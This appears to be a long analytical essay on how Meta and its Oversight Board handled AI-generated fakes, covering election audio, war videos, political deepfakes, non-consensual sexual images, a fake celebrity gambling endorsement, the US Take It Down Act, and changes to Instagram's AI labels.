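A day after the user appealed to the Board, Meta found three other posts with the same audio, which together had more than 1.5 million views. According to the Oversight Board's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, Meta consulted a news outlet from outside the region and a member of its Trusted Partner programme, a network of organisations and researchers that report content to the company. They pointed to stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and the results of AI-detection tools. Meta also considered how close the election was, the lack of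 Kurdish-language fact-checkers, and comments from users who seemed to believe the recording. It put High Risk labels on the posts it had assessed, but not on the one the user had reported.

Meta told the Board that it had not labelled every copy because some posts might be debunking or condemning the recording, and a label on those could confuse people. This is a sensible objection to automatic labelling. A news programme that replays a fake to expose it raises the same problem, and the Board's recommendation to label "all content with the same manipulated media" does not solve it. But the objection does not explain why Meta left this post unlabelled. The outlet told the Board that it had shared the clip as a news item without comment, and the caption presented the recording as real, so a person reading the post could have seen within seconds that it was not a debunking.

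The Board overturned Meta's decision and required a High Risk label. It called Meta's failure to label all instances of the audio "incoherent and unjustifiable", partly because Meta had accepted the Biden recommendation about identical copies. Meta had already decided that the same recording met the "particularly high risk" test, so it and the Board did not disagree about what the term meant. The inconsistency came from how Meta found and matched copies, and a more precise definition would not have prevented it.

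The choice between the two labels also depends on how sure Meta is that someone used AI. The High Risk AI label states this as a fact. When Meta is less sure, it uses the High Risk label, which reads "may have been digitally created or altered to seem real". Two reviewers who agree that a recording is dangerous could therefore choose different labels because they trust a detection tool to different degrees. In this case, many viewers might not have understood either label, because Meta did not translate its labels into Sorani Kurdish, although people can set Facebook to that language.

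### The pro-Duterte protest footage

In March 2025 the Philippine authorities sent former president Rodrigo Duterte to the International Criminal Court in the Netherlands. A few days later a Facebook user reshared a video that seemed to show a crowd there chanting his name. The footage came from an unrelated protest in Serbia, and someone had added the chants, a patriotic Tagalog song and the word "Netherland". The original post had about 100,000 views.

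The Oversight Board's *Manipulated Video Should Have High-Risk Label* summarises the November 2025 ruling. Meta's systems had flagged the original post as possible misinformation, queued it for fact-checkers and temporarily lowered it in feeds outside the United States. Fact-checkers in the Philippines had rated several similar videos false but did not review this one.

Meta and the Board agreed that the post should stay up, because it contained none of the falsehoods about voting that Meta removes. They disagreed over three other terms. Meta gave this kind of content priority in fact-checking during elections, and the Board thought the arrest of a former head of state was an equally critical event. The Board considered the video "near-identical" to ones that fact-checkers had already rated, though it accepted that Meta would struggle to match such videos at scale. It also found that the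 video needed a High Risk label, because it was photorealistic and had a high risk of deceiving people during a major public event. In the Biden decision, the Board had advised Meta to ignore the method of manipulation. This case supports that advice, because a false soundtrack on real footage deceived people without AI-generated images.

The Board formally upheld Meta's decision on the Duterte video, although it found that the video should have had a High Risk label. It had found the same fault in the Kurdish case and overturned Meta. The outcomes differed because the Board reviewed Meta's decision to leave the Duterte video up, but reviewed its decision not to label the Kurdish recording. A tally of the Board's verdicts would therefore count two very similar findings as opposite results.

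### The Haifa video and Meta's reply

Nobody at Meta had reviewed the Haifa video when the Oversight Board selected the case, although the video had more than 700,000 views and six users had filed nine reports. Meta later decided it was too late to add a label. In March 2026 the Board overturned that decision and found that the video should have had a High Risk AI label.

The Board agreed that the video did not qualify for removal but objected to how Meta had decided this. Meta had relied on the fact that no Trusted Partner had flagged the video, without analysing the risk of harm. Many of those partners were telling the Board at the time that Meta had become less responsive to them. In its own analysis, the Board concluded that the video had probably added to the distress of people it deceived. But it saw no sign that such fakes were provoking violence between communities in Israel, and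 thought this one unlikely to influence the government's response.

In its legality analysis, the Board objected that the only detailed public description of the labels was in its own decisions, and that Meta had "seemingly broad discretion" over penalties for failing to disclose AI use. Both complaints are about secrecy. The Board did not ask Meta to define "particularly high" or "materially", although those words give reviewers much of their discretion. Even if Meta published everything the Board asked for, two reviewers could still set the threshold differently.

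The Board's reasoning is weaker on legitimate aim. It repeated its view from the Biden case that stopping people from being misled does not by itself justify restricting speech, and identified the legitimate aim of Meta's misinformation policy as reducing the risk of imminent violence or physical harm. Yet it had just found that the Haifa video was unlikely to cause such harm, so the decision justifies the label by a risk that the Board considered low. A label might still serve another aim, such as helping civilians in a war find reliable information, and the Board did mention their vulnerability when it discussed proportionality. It might also have argued that a label hardly restricts speech.

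To assess proportionality, the Board considered that the page posed as a news source, that the war was ongoing, that similar fakes were spreading rapidly across several platforms, and that pages could earn money from them. The Board found a label much less intrusive than removal because it would inform people while leaving the video up. Several of these factors concern the page and the situation more than the video, so the same clip might not need a High Risk AI label on a film student's page a year later.

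Meta answered the Board's seven recommendations on 8 May 2026. *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* (Mansour, 2026), a critical article by the Board's co-chair, describes the reply. Meta refused to create a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content. It said its existing crisis procedures already met the recommendation not to depend on outside partners for warnings about dangerous misinformation. It reported partial progress on Content Credentials, detection tools, and provenance data and watermarks for content from its own AI tools. It was still assessing whether it could apply the High Risk labels more often and more consistently, and whether it could publish its penalties for non-disclosure.

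The recommendation about High Risk labels is the most relevant to consistency, but feasibility assessments can take a long time. Mansour noted that a few earlier recommendations had been under assessment for more than two years, although Meta had at least partly implemented three-quarters of the Board's recommendations since 2021. In a ruling about hateful content, the Oversight Board (2026) counted 73 recommendations still "in progress" in May 2026, some since 2023.

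### The Hungarian case that ended without a ruling

On 4 November 2025, a Hungarian political page posted an eight-second, apparently AI-generated video of Péter Magyar, then the main opposition leader, raging about automated campaign calls. It drew more than 100,000 views, and 209 users reported it within three weeks. Meta sent one of those reports for review, and an automated decision left the post up, according to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026).

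Meta told the Board that it would not have labelled the Hungarian video even if someone had flagged it to the policy teams when it first appeared, because it was posted "well in advance of a critical event", the election of April 2026, and seemed "intended for comedic effect". Meta therefore considered it too early to label this video, whereas it considered the Haifa video too late to label. The published provision on manipulated media includes neither timing criterion, so a reviewer who had only the public text could reasonably have labelled both posts.

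The evidence that the video was a joke is mixed. More than 1,400 of its roughly 3,000 reactions were laughing ones, but people may laugh at a politician's tantrum because they think it happened. EFCSN (2026), a network of European fact-checking organisations, described exaggerated gestures and a voice unlike Magyar's. It also said the video referred to a leak of data about 200,000 activists and supporters from the mobile app of Magyar's party, one of the main news stories of that month, and thought the Board had missed this context. The context makes it easier to call the subject "a matter of public importance", regardless of the election date.

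The Board never decided the question in the Hungarian case because the user who posted the video deleted it after a panel had begun to deliberate. In May 2026 the Board ended its review because it could no longer restore or examine the content. By contrast, the Board still ruled on the Haifa video after Meta had removed it. A poster who expects an unwelcome precedent can therefore prevent it by deleting the post.

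### One faked sentence, several readings

The case of the Scottish councillor is the clearest example of careful people reading the same text differently. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted an album that began with a short, apparently AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor appeared to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women, because white people do that too". The album also contained a video of a man at a protest, with apparently AI-generated audio of him praising Antifa, and a seemingly genuine photograph of the councillor and other named women at a demonstration against the far right. The caption accused the councillor of tax evasion without evidence. The album and the video together received more than 5,000 views.

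The councillor and another user reported the video for bullying and harassment. Meta's software did not send the reports or the later appeals to a human reviewer. The reasons Meta gave therefore come from specialists who examined the post only after the Board had selected it, as with the Haifa video.

Meta concluded that the video broke no rule. Its protection against unwanted manipulated images covers private adults but not adult public figures. Its Hateful Conduct policy prohibits attacks on groups of people, but according to Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the company read the sentence as a claim about "some refugees", not all or most of them. Meta also didn't think the video needed a label, because it regarded the post as satirical. The Oversight Board also recorded as reasons that the post had received little engagement and that the user had not posted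 it during an election or crisis.

On 17 September 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision and ordered the company to remove the video. In the Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the majority reasoned that the sentence accused refugees as an entire group of serious crime and predatory sexual behaviour. A minority did not consider the sentence hate speech. They thought it attacked the politician's supposed opinions and that, as political speech, it should face a higher threshold for removal.

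The wording gives some support to each of these readings. "They" refers to refugees without qualification, and people who insult a group seldom say "all", which favours the majority's reading. But the second half of the sentence makes an equally unqualified accusation against white people, and hardly anyone would take it to mean that white people in general are rapists, which favours Meta's "some". The minority's reading depends on the purpose of the fake. Its maker gave the councillor an absurd and repellent opinion, presumably to ridicule her and people who share her politics. But the ridicule works only if the audience already associates refugees with rape.

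The Board also considered what Meta should have done if the video had not been hate speech. A majority found that misinformation alone did not justify removal and favoured a High Risk AI label. One minority thought that label too restrictive and preferred an AI Info label. Another minority would have removed the video as misinformation, because the harm was grave and Meta in practice applies few AI labels.

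Meta and the Board's members between them proposed no action, a mild label, a strong label, and removal on two different grounds. A longer definition of "particularly high risk" would resolve only part of this disagreement. The dispute over hate speech was about what a sentence meant and who its target was. The members who wanted removal as misinformation were influenced by Meta's record of enforcement, which no definition of deception would change. By their reasoning, the same video might need only a label on a platform that applied labels reliably.

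The Board found that the councillor, as an elected official, had less protection from bullying than a private person, so the video did not break that policy. Its summary records no dissent on this point. The distinction is comparatively firm, since a reviewer can usually find out whether someone holds office.

### Whether the Board is consistent

The Board's findings about labels have followed a regular pattern, though its formal verdicts have not.

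| Case | Views | Meta's decision on a label | Board's view of a label | Formal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | About 30 | No label; the policy provided only for removal | Meta should introduce labels | Upheld |
| Kurdish audio | About 200,000 | None on this copy | High Risk | Overturned |
| Duterte protest | About 100,000 for the original post | None | High Risk | Upheld |
| Haifa | More than 700,000 | None | High Risk AI | Overturned |
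| Scottish councillor | More than 5,000 | None | High Risk AI, by a majority, if the video had not been hate speech | Overturned; removed as hate speech |

The Board has favoured a High Risk label in all four cases since Meta introduced them. These rulings are consistent, but they show little about where the Board would place the threshold, because in none of them did it identify a realistic fake that falls just below it. The Hungarian video might have provided one. The Board also chooses its cases, and it has little reason to choose a post that plainly needed no label.

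The Board's paraphrases of Meta's test make it harder to tell how high the threshold is. The Board loosened Meta's wording in the Haifa case and did much the same in two others, finding "a high risk of deceiving the public" in the Kurdish case and referring to a "significant potential to deceive users" for the Duterte video. All three versions omit Meta's word "particularly". Either the Board thinks the word adds nothing, or it has been applying a lower threshold than the one Meta wrote.

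The councillor case adds to that suspicion. In the Kurdish case the Board relied on the approaching election and the 200,000 views, and in the Haifa case on a viral video posted at a critical moment in a war. The councillor was not up for election in 2026 and her video had only 5,000 views, but the majority still thought it should have had a High Risk AI label. It may have reasoned that immigration is always a matter of public importance in Britain, or that fakes do particular damage to local politicians, who often lack the resources to respond. But the majority also asked Meta to expand the situations in which it can apply High Risk labels. If the existing test already covered the councillor's video, it is unclear how much Meta needed to expand it.

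The Board has treated visible flaws both as protection against deception and as evidence of fabrication. In the Biden case, it counted the obvious loop as a reason to think the video would not mislead people. Meta told the Board that it looked for similar clues, including mouth movements that did not match the sound. The councillor's video had that flaw, and the Board cited it as a sign of fabrication but still considered the portrayal realistic. In the Haifa case, the Board thought that some unrealistic white birds should have prompted Meta to consider a label.

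These positions are compatible, but they show why the test is difficult to apply. A visible flaw makes it easier to show that someone used AI but harder to show a serious risk of deception, and a High Risk AI label requires both. The label therefore suits fakes that fool a casual viewer but not an expert, and reviewers have to decide how carefully an ordinary person watches. Reviewers who assume people are scrolling on a phone will label more posts than those who assume people watch a video twice.

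The Board has also changed its emphasis on AI. In 2024 it argued that Meta should not treat AI fakes differently from fakes made with ordinary editing tools. In 2026 it asked for a separate Community Standard for AI-generated content, reasoning that it would mainly deal with provenance, labelling and disclosure, which concern honest uses of AI as well as deceptive ones. A reviewer would still need to know whether a false soundtrack like the one on the Duterte video belonged under the new standard or the old one.

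### How high the threshold should be

In its comment on the Hungarian case, EFCSN argued that Meta's threshold is too high and that content should be labeled whenever there is a reasonable risk that it could materially deceive a significant part of the public. Most people look at a post only briefly, so a realistic fake of a plausible event may mislead them even if a careful viewer would notice the flaws. The network would not exempt satire that people could mistake for real events, since a label does not spoil the joke and ridicule is an effective way to campaign. It also would not consider how close an election is, because fakes affect public debate all year.

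The fact-checkers investigate only claims that are both harmful and widespread, because investigation takes skilled work. They did not want the same threshold applied to labels, which software could in principle add to large numbers of posts at almost no extra cost. Labels would also help fact-checkers decide where to concentrate. But EFCSN conceded that, to its knowledge, no technology yet labels AI-generated content reliably. Until one does, a lower threshold for labels means either more work for the people who apply the escalation-only rule or more mistakes by software.

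The argument for a high threshold is that it protects free expression. In the Biden decision, the Oversight Board argued that misleading media with no connection to harm is not always objectionable, and that people also manipulate media for humour, parody and satire. Meta calls "voice" its paramount value. A platform that attaches a warning to political satire tells the audience that it considers the work dangerous, and the minority of councillors who preferred the AI Info label evidently thought that wording matters. Frequent labelling mistakes would also help people who want to discredit real footage. In about a third of the cases analysed by the rapid response force of the human rights group WITNESS (2026), people had falsely called authentic media AI-generated. Those cases are not a random sample, but they show that people often make this accusation against real footage.

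The free-expression argument is much stronger against removing a post than against labelling it. It is also stronger against the High Risk labels than against AI Info, which only describes how the content was made. As a compromise, Meta could apply AI Info to any realistic synthetic media about public affairs, including satire, and reserve the High Risk labels for posts that meet its stricter test. This would not satisfy WITNESS, which argued that even clearly labelled fakes can reinforce a political narrative if people see enough of them. But it would have put a label on the Haifa, Hungarian and Scottish videos if reviewers had found them.

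A lower threshold would not necessarily make decisions more consistent, because "reasonable risk" and "significant part of the public" are as vague as the words they would replace. EFCSN's other two proposals, to stop considering satire and timing, are more promising. Reviewers would have two fewer questions to disagree about, and Meta could no longer decide that one fake came too early and another too late.

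The right threshold also depends on what the label does. At the time of the Haifa decision, a mistaken High Risk AI label did the poster relatively little harm. If Meta combined a lower threshold with the demotion that some Board members want, a reviewer's doubtful judgement about whether a joke was convincing could stop a political post from circulating.

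## Oversight Board decisions on fakes of identifiable people

A label can correct a false belief about a war or an election, but it helps much less when someone puts a woman's face on a naked body, because the picture can humiliate her even if nobody thinks it is real. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on five posts that used a particular person's likeness to degrade that person or trick others, and concluded that all five should come down. Meta had left four of them up without a human reviewer looking at the reports.

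### Two explicit images

On 25 July 2024 the Board ruled on two AI-generated images of naked women, each resembling a public figure. The first resembled an Indian woman. An Instagram account that shared only AI-generated or manipulated images of Indian women had posted it beside a similar picture of her in beachwear, which was probably the source. The second, which appeared in a Facebook group for AI creations, resembled an American woman named in the caption and showed someone groping her. Meta had left the first image up and removed the second.

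Williams (2024) reported in *Meta Oversight Board Announces Plans to Rule on Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* that the Board had paired the cases to see whether Meta protected women equally in different markets.

Both images fell under Meta's bullying and harassment policy, which banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" of anyone, famous or not, according to the Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024). Meta presumed that people did not want such images of themselves, so neither woman had to show that she objected. After Meta's specialists reviewed both images, they and the Board agreed that both broke the rule. The outcomes differed because of what happened before anyone applied the rule.

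Another user had already posted the same American image. Meta's policy specialists removed that copy, and the image was added to a Media Matching Service bank. Software converts each image in the bank into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and removes matching uploads. That software removed the American post that the Board reviewed.

Meta had not added the Indian image to its bank of images to remove automatically. A user reported it as pornography, but no reviewer looked at the report within 48 hours, and Meta's software closed it. The software also closed the user's appeal. Meta told the Board that it could automatically close unreviewed reports after 48 hours if its technology did not detect a high likelihood of a violation, except for reports of child sexual abuse material. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case.

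The person who posted the American image also appealed, and the software closed that appeal as well. Automatic closure left each post as it was, whether the appeal asked Meta to remove or restore it. It also made outcomes depend on workload, because two identical reports could end differently if reviewers had time to read only one of them.

Meta removed the Indian image but did not bank it until the Board asked why it hadn't. Meta explained that its internal teams generally had to approve each addition because banking could lead to too many removals. It had banked the American image after media reports that the image was circulating, and had found no such reports about the Indian one. Press coverage is a reasonable sign that an image is spreading, but a poor measure of the harm to the person shown. The Board pointed out that private individuals seldom get such coverage and may have to find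 and report every copy themselves. Two cases are not enough to show that Meta generally protects American women better, but a bank that depends on press coverage will favour people whom journalists already write about.

Meta's separate policy on adult nudity was more precise. It prohibited "fully nude close-ups of buttocks" and the squeezing of breasts, which it defined as a grabbing motion with curved fingers that left marks and visibly changed the breast's shape. The American image met the second definition. The Indian image showed the woman from behind but was not a close-up, so it broke neither rule. Reviewers could probably apply these definitions consistently, but the definitions did not account for the lack of consent that made both images harmful.

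The user who reported the Indian image as pornography cited a policy that the image did not break. This was an easy mistake to make, since even the RATI Foundation, an Indian organisation that helps victims get AI-generated sexual images removed from Meta's platforms, told the Board that it had never heard of the "photoshop" rule. The Board recommended moving the rule into the Adult Sexual Exploitation policy, replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and using a broader term than "photoshop".

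### The fake endorsement in Brazil

In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to recommend Plinko, an online game where a ball drops down a board of pegs. The video used an imitation of his voice to claim that players could earn more than a schoolteacher or a bus driver. The voice did not match his lip movements, and the download link led to a different game. According to the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, the post drew more than 600,000 views and over 50 user reports.

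One user reported the video as a scam and then appealed, but Meta sent neither complaint to a human reviewer. According to Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025), the Board selected the case on 6 February 2025. It overturned Meta's decision that June, after Meta had already agreed that the post was fraudulent and removed it.

Meta prohibited pretending "to be a famous person in an attempt to scam or defraud", but only specialists could apply the rule, to cases escalated to them. A frontline reviewer who noticed the mismatched lips and recognised the scam could not have used it to remove the video. Meta said that specialists had to confirm the celebrity had not endorsed the product, and that frontline reviewers in different regions might interpret "fake persona" differently, which would "introduce inconsistencies in enforcement".

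Meta may well have been right about consistency, because leaving nearly all fake endorsements up treats nearly all of them the same way. If frontline reviewers could remove them, outcomes would probably vary more, but far fewer scams would stay up. That seems better for a rule against fraud, unless reviewers also remove many genuine endorsements. The Board thought this risk was manageable because celebrities are likely to have other protections, such as contacts at Meta or cross-check, Meta's system of extra review for certain accounts.

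The Oversight Board recommended giving frontline reviewers a list of signs to look for, such as watermarks, metadata, and sound that does not match the picture. These would make the decision easier, but they indicate manipulation and do not prove fraud. For example, a footballer might approve an advertisement that uses AI to dub his voice into another language, and his lips might not match the words. Better AI tools will also leave fewer visible errors. The misleading link is a more durable sign, and a reviewer could check it by following it. Meta later confirmed that the post had also broken its spam policy.

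Someone had paid to boost the post, which created an advertisement with the same video. Meta had already disabled that advertisement for breaking its advertising standards, but the original post stayed up because the finding did not trigger a review under the Community Standards. The Board suggested that such findings should trigger a review in future.

The Board considered the fraud rule clear enough, unlike the "photoshop" rule, but the people handling ordinary reports had no authority to apply it.

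### The sexualised video of a private person

Ronaldo's face is famous, so a reviewer could see whom the video imitated. It was much harder to identify the woman in an eight-second video posted on Instagram in September 2025, which showed her adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Two users reported it as pornography and one appealed, but no human reviewed the reports or the appeal. The user who appealed told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had not consented and had already closed her account.

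The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* explains that Meta's Adult Sexual Exploitation policy sets three conditions for removing non-consensual intimate imagery. The imagery must be non-commercial and produced in a private setting. The person must be nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity, or in a sexually suggestive pose. There must be a sign that the person did not consent to the imagery being shared. That sign can be a vengeful caption or comment, an independent source such as a police record or media report, or a report from the person shown or someone with the same name.

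After the Board selected the video, Meta's specialists reviewed it and left it up but restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because nobody had reported being the person shown. It added that the video would have broken the policy if she had reported it herself.

Reviewers can apply such a requirement consistently. Meta justified it by saying that it could not reliably verify reports from people who claimed to act for someone else, and that false claims could lead it to remove images shared by consenting adults. But the lack of a report is weak evidence that a person does not exist. This woman had closed her account, so she may never have seen the video.

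The "photoshop" rule presumed that she had not consented and did not require a report from her, but Meta decided that the video was not explicit enough to break it. Only the Adult Sexual Exploitation policy counted lingerie, which the video showed her wearing, as near nudity, and that policy required evidence that she had not consented.

The Board overturned Meta's decision on 23 June 2026, according to MLex's *Meta must bolster moderation of deepfakes of non-public figures, Oversight Board says* (2026). It found that the video met all three conditions because AI-generated impersonation is "non-consensual by default". That presumption helps only once someone has established that the video impersonates a real person, which Meta doubted. The Board relied on the friend's statement, the kind of third-party claim that Meta does not accept in routine review.

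The Board wanted reviewers to look for evidence of impersonation in captions, page titles and comments. If they found none and the poster had disclosed the use of AI, they could conclude that the person was invented. Someone who wanted to humiliate a former partner might exploit this by disclosing that the video was made with AI, leaving out her name and sending it to people who would recognise her.

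The first condition is also hard to apply to AI-generated content, which isn't filmed in any setting, private or not. In 2024 the policy covered imagery that was either non-commercial or produced in a private setting. By 2026 the imagery had to be both, so the policy might not cover an account that sells fake nudes of a real woman. The Board had recommended in 2024 that neither requirement apply to AI-generated sexual images. Meta added such images to the policy in October 2025 but still did not treat the use of AI as a sign that the person shown had not consented.

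To make reporting easier, the Board recommended letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report for them. This would not help people who had closed their accounts without naming anyone. Some Board members therefore also wanted Meta to consider accepting reports from any account holder who recognised someone who had no account.

Before the Board ruled, the Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argued that Meta had judged the video only under its adult nudity policy. The Board's decision shows that Meta had also considered two other policies. But the Institute's objection to the age restriction is sound, because hiding the video from teenagers did not stop adults from sharing it. The Board rejected the restriction for much the same reason.

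### The campaigner's invented health advice

In the fourth case, a young woman had given a news interview as a volunteer for a campaign on women's health education in ethnic minority communities. Someone then used AI to make a video in which she announced that she had been appointed to an official health role. The video also showed her exercising, and giving advice about eating while she ate junk food. She had not discussed diet or exercise in the real interview.

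The post had more than 5,000 views, 200 reactions and 50 comments, several of which mocked the campaigner's weight and hijab, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). This was a small part of the abuse. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed, Calls Meta's Safeguards Inadequate* (2026), citing the *Guardian*, reported that manipulated images and videos of her had received tens of millions of views online. A user reported the post for bullying and then appealed, but Meta sent neither the report nor the appeal for human review.

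After the Board selected the case, Meta gave three reasons for leaving the video up. First, the policy banned "statements of inferiority about physical appearance", and the video contained no explicit statement of that kind. Meta accepted that the combination of exercise and junk food could be read as an implicit comment on the woman's looks. Second, the policy protected private adults from "unwanted manipulated imagery" only if they reported it themselves, and she had not. Third, Meta said this rule covered changes to a person's face or body, not invented conduct.

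Few people would guess the third restriction from the words "unwanted manipulated imagery". On Meta's reading, a video that made the campaigner look heavier could break the rule if she reported it. A video that left her body unchanged but showed her eating junk food while giving health advice could not break it, although it might humiliate her just as much. The policy Meta applied to the altered Biden video in 2023 had a similar gap. It covered invented words but not invented actions, whereas the imagery rule covered neither.

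On 17 September 2026 the Board overturned Meta's decision, and Meta said it would comply within seven days, according to Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the Board found that the video broke the bullying and harassment policy. The Board also recommended that Meta widen "unwanted manipulated imagery" to cover deepfakes of private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did.

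That recommendation suggests the Board did not think it could rely on the existing rule to cover invented conduct. It probably based its finding on the policy's protection against attacks on appearance, treating the video's implied message as an insult. This would resolve the campaigner's case but would not cover invented conduct in general. A fake video of a private person shoplifting or praising a party she opposes might not mock her appearance. Until Meta changes its definition, reviewers may have no clear ground for removing such a video under the bullying policy, even if she reports it.

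The Board decided this case and the councillor's on the same day and made nine recommendations in them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

### Fame, consent and who has to report

| Fake | Person shown | Did Meta require evidence that the person objected? | Meta's view after specialist review | Board's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
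| Two explicit images | Public figures | No | Remove both | Remove both |
| Gambling endorsement | Public figure | No, but specialists had to check that the endorsement was false | Remove | Remove |
| Sexualised video | Private person | Yes | Keep up for adults only | Remove |
| Health advice | Private person | Yes, a report from her | Keep up | Remove |

Meta's bullying policy is meant to protect private people more than public figures. Yet after specialists reviewed these posts, Meta favoured removing all three fakes of famous people and neither of the two fakes of private people. Five posts is a tiny sample, and they differed in other ways, since the images of the two public figures in the 2024 cases were much more explicit. But the outcomes also depended partly on how Meta established the facts. Reviewers can recognise a famous face, and journalists may already have exposed the fake,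 whereas Meta often needed a private victim to come forward.

Public figures have less protection in other respects, as the Scottish councillor's case showed. But the distinction between public figures and private people is harder to apply to a volunteer who has given one news interview than to an elected official. If publicity alone made someone a public figure, harassers could weaken a victim's protection by drawing attention to her. Meta avoided this problem by treating the campaigner as a private person.

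Sexual content affected the outcome mainly by changing what evidence reviewers needed that a fake was unwanted. Under the "photoshop" rule, they could presume this if the fake was sufficiently explicit. For milder sexual images they needed some evidence that the person had not consented, and for non-sexual manipulation they needed a report from the person shown. This makes some sense, because people are more likely to welcome a silly fake of themselves than a pornographic one. Requiring a personal report also stops strangers from using the rule to remove jokes that the person does not mind. But this requirement works only if victims know about the post and can report it.

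Presuming a lack of consent makes decisions more uniform, but it means platforms will sometimes remove an image that the person shown had approved. The Board accepted this risk for AI-generated sexual images in 2024 but rejected a presumption covering all intimate imagery because it expected too many wrongful removals.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated deepfakes. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such imagery within 48 hours of a valid request. The person shown, or an authorised representative, must sign the request, which must identify the image and state a good-faith belief that the person did not consent to its publication. The platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer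 protection agency, enforces the removal requirements.

The Act requires platforms to remove content within 48 hours of a valid request, whereas in the Indian case Meta's software closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours. The Act also lets victims authorise someone else to act for them, similar to the trusted accounts the Board recommended. The friend who reported the Instagram video could have made a valid request only if the woman had authorised it and the Act covered the video.

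The Act's definition of intimate imagery is narrower than Meta's, limited mainly to sexually explicit conduct and uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples. Visible underwear would not normally qualify. The American image seems the most likely of the five to meet the definition, while the Indian image might fall outside it because it showed the woman from behind. The Ronaldo and campaigner videos were not sexual. The statutory list is easier to apply than "near nudity", but it leaves out many degrading fakes.

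Before Congress passed the Act, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that platforms would remove lawful material. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against image-based abuse, supported the criminal ban but thought the removal procedure could be misused. Their concern is plausible because a platform risks federal enforcement if it wrongly refuses a request, but is protected if it removes lawful material in good faith. The Act also gives the person who posted the image no formal right to contest the removal.

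The main reply is that delay can cause severe and lasting harm, and the Oversight Board noted in 2024 that even a 48-hour wait could be damaging. The signature and the good-faith statement also give some protection against careless requests. But a reviewer who can see within seconds whether an image shows nudity may not be able to establish within two days whether the person consented. If platforms accept requesters' claims without checking them, their decisions will be consistent, but most of their mistakes will be wrongful removals.

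Meta's preparations were incomplete when the duty began, or shortly before. In its June 2026 ruling, published five weeks after the deadline, the Oversight Board said that only residents of Texas and Florida could use Meta's specialised form for reporting intimate imagery. Meta said it was extending the form to all US residents. People elsewhere could use Meta's ordinary reporting channels, so the form's limited availability does not prove that Meta broke the law. But experts told the Board that generic categories such as "nudity" or "harassment" often led to inconsistent outcomes.

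The number of images platforms remove under the Act cannot settle the argument about over-removal, since a high total could reflect many victims or many false claims. An auditor would have to sample the removed images and find out whether the people shown had consented. That would mean asking some victims to discuss the images again, and platforms may no longer have copies.

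## Label policies and individual decisions that platforms reversed

In several of the cases above, Meta looked closely at a post only after the Oversight Board had selected it, and then changed its decision. Platforms also reverse themselves without the Board, often after complaints from creators or questions from journalists. A platform may do so because it has replaced a bad rule, corrected a factual error, or examined the post for the first time, so a reversal does not always mean that it had treated similar cases differently.

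### How Meta's labels changed

In 2024, partly on the Board's advice, Meta began to rely on labels rather than removal for manipulated media. Čejková (2026), in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*, describes this as part of a wider move from removing content to letting users judge it for themselves.

The labels depended on metadata. The Decoder reported that Meta was working with Google, OpenAI, Adobe and others on common ways of marking AI-generated files, including C2PA and IPTC, a metadata standard from the news industry.

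In May 2024 Meta began labelling posts "Made with AI", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which summarises a case study that Meta submitted to the non-profit. Photographers soon objected that the label was appearing on real pictures they had only retouched. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", but this did not change which images got the label, as PetaPixel noted in *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again*. Within three months Meta moved the label into the post's menu for images that its systems detected had only been edited with AI, and kept it on the post itself for images that AI had generated. Meta said it wanted labels "more in line with peoples' expectations".

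Those labels described individual posts. On 4 May 2026 Instagram announced a test of an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts, for people who "often create with AI". Digital Camera World's *This optional Instagram “AI creator” label is a step* quotes Instagram's explanation that the label would help people understand how content is made and "who's behind it". Two months before the announcement, the Oversight Board had called for separate rules on AI content, and in December 2025 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had written that "authenticity is fast becoming a scarce resource". Either may have influenced the test, though Instagram credited neither in that explanation.

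Creators lost nothing by leaving the label off. Instagram promised that adding it would not affect recommendations, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*, but accounts that made money by seeming human still had a reason to omit it. Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* describes half a dozen synthetic influencers who had about a million Instagram followers combined and posted fake photographs with celebrities. Most did not disclose that they were synthetic.

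On 31 August 2026 Instagram renamed the label "AI-generated profile" and said it would limit recommendations for profiles that featured an AI-generated person without the label, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026). Labelled profiles would keep their reach. An unlabelled profile that lost its place in Reels and Explore could regain it by adding the label or winning an appeal.

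Instagram's stated reason was that "people don't like seeing a profile that seems human" and learning later that it isn't. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* also cites earlier press reports. *Wired* had found AI-generated male influencers promoting a gay dating app, the *New York Times* had found hundreds of AI wellness personalities promoting health supplements, and the *Guardian* had found AI creators advertising brands without disclosing that they were AI. The timing suggests that these reports influenced Instagram's decision, but users could have been complaining about the same accounts.

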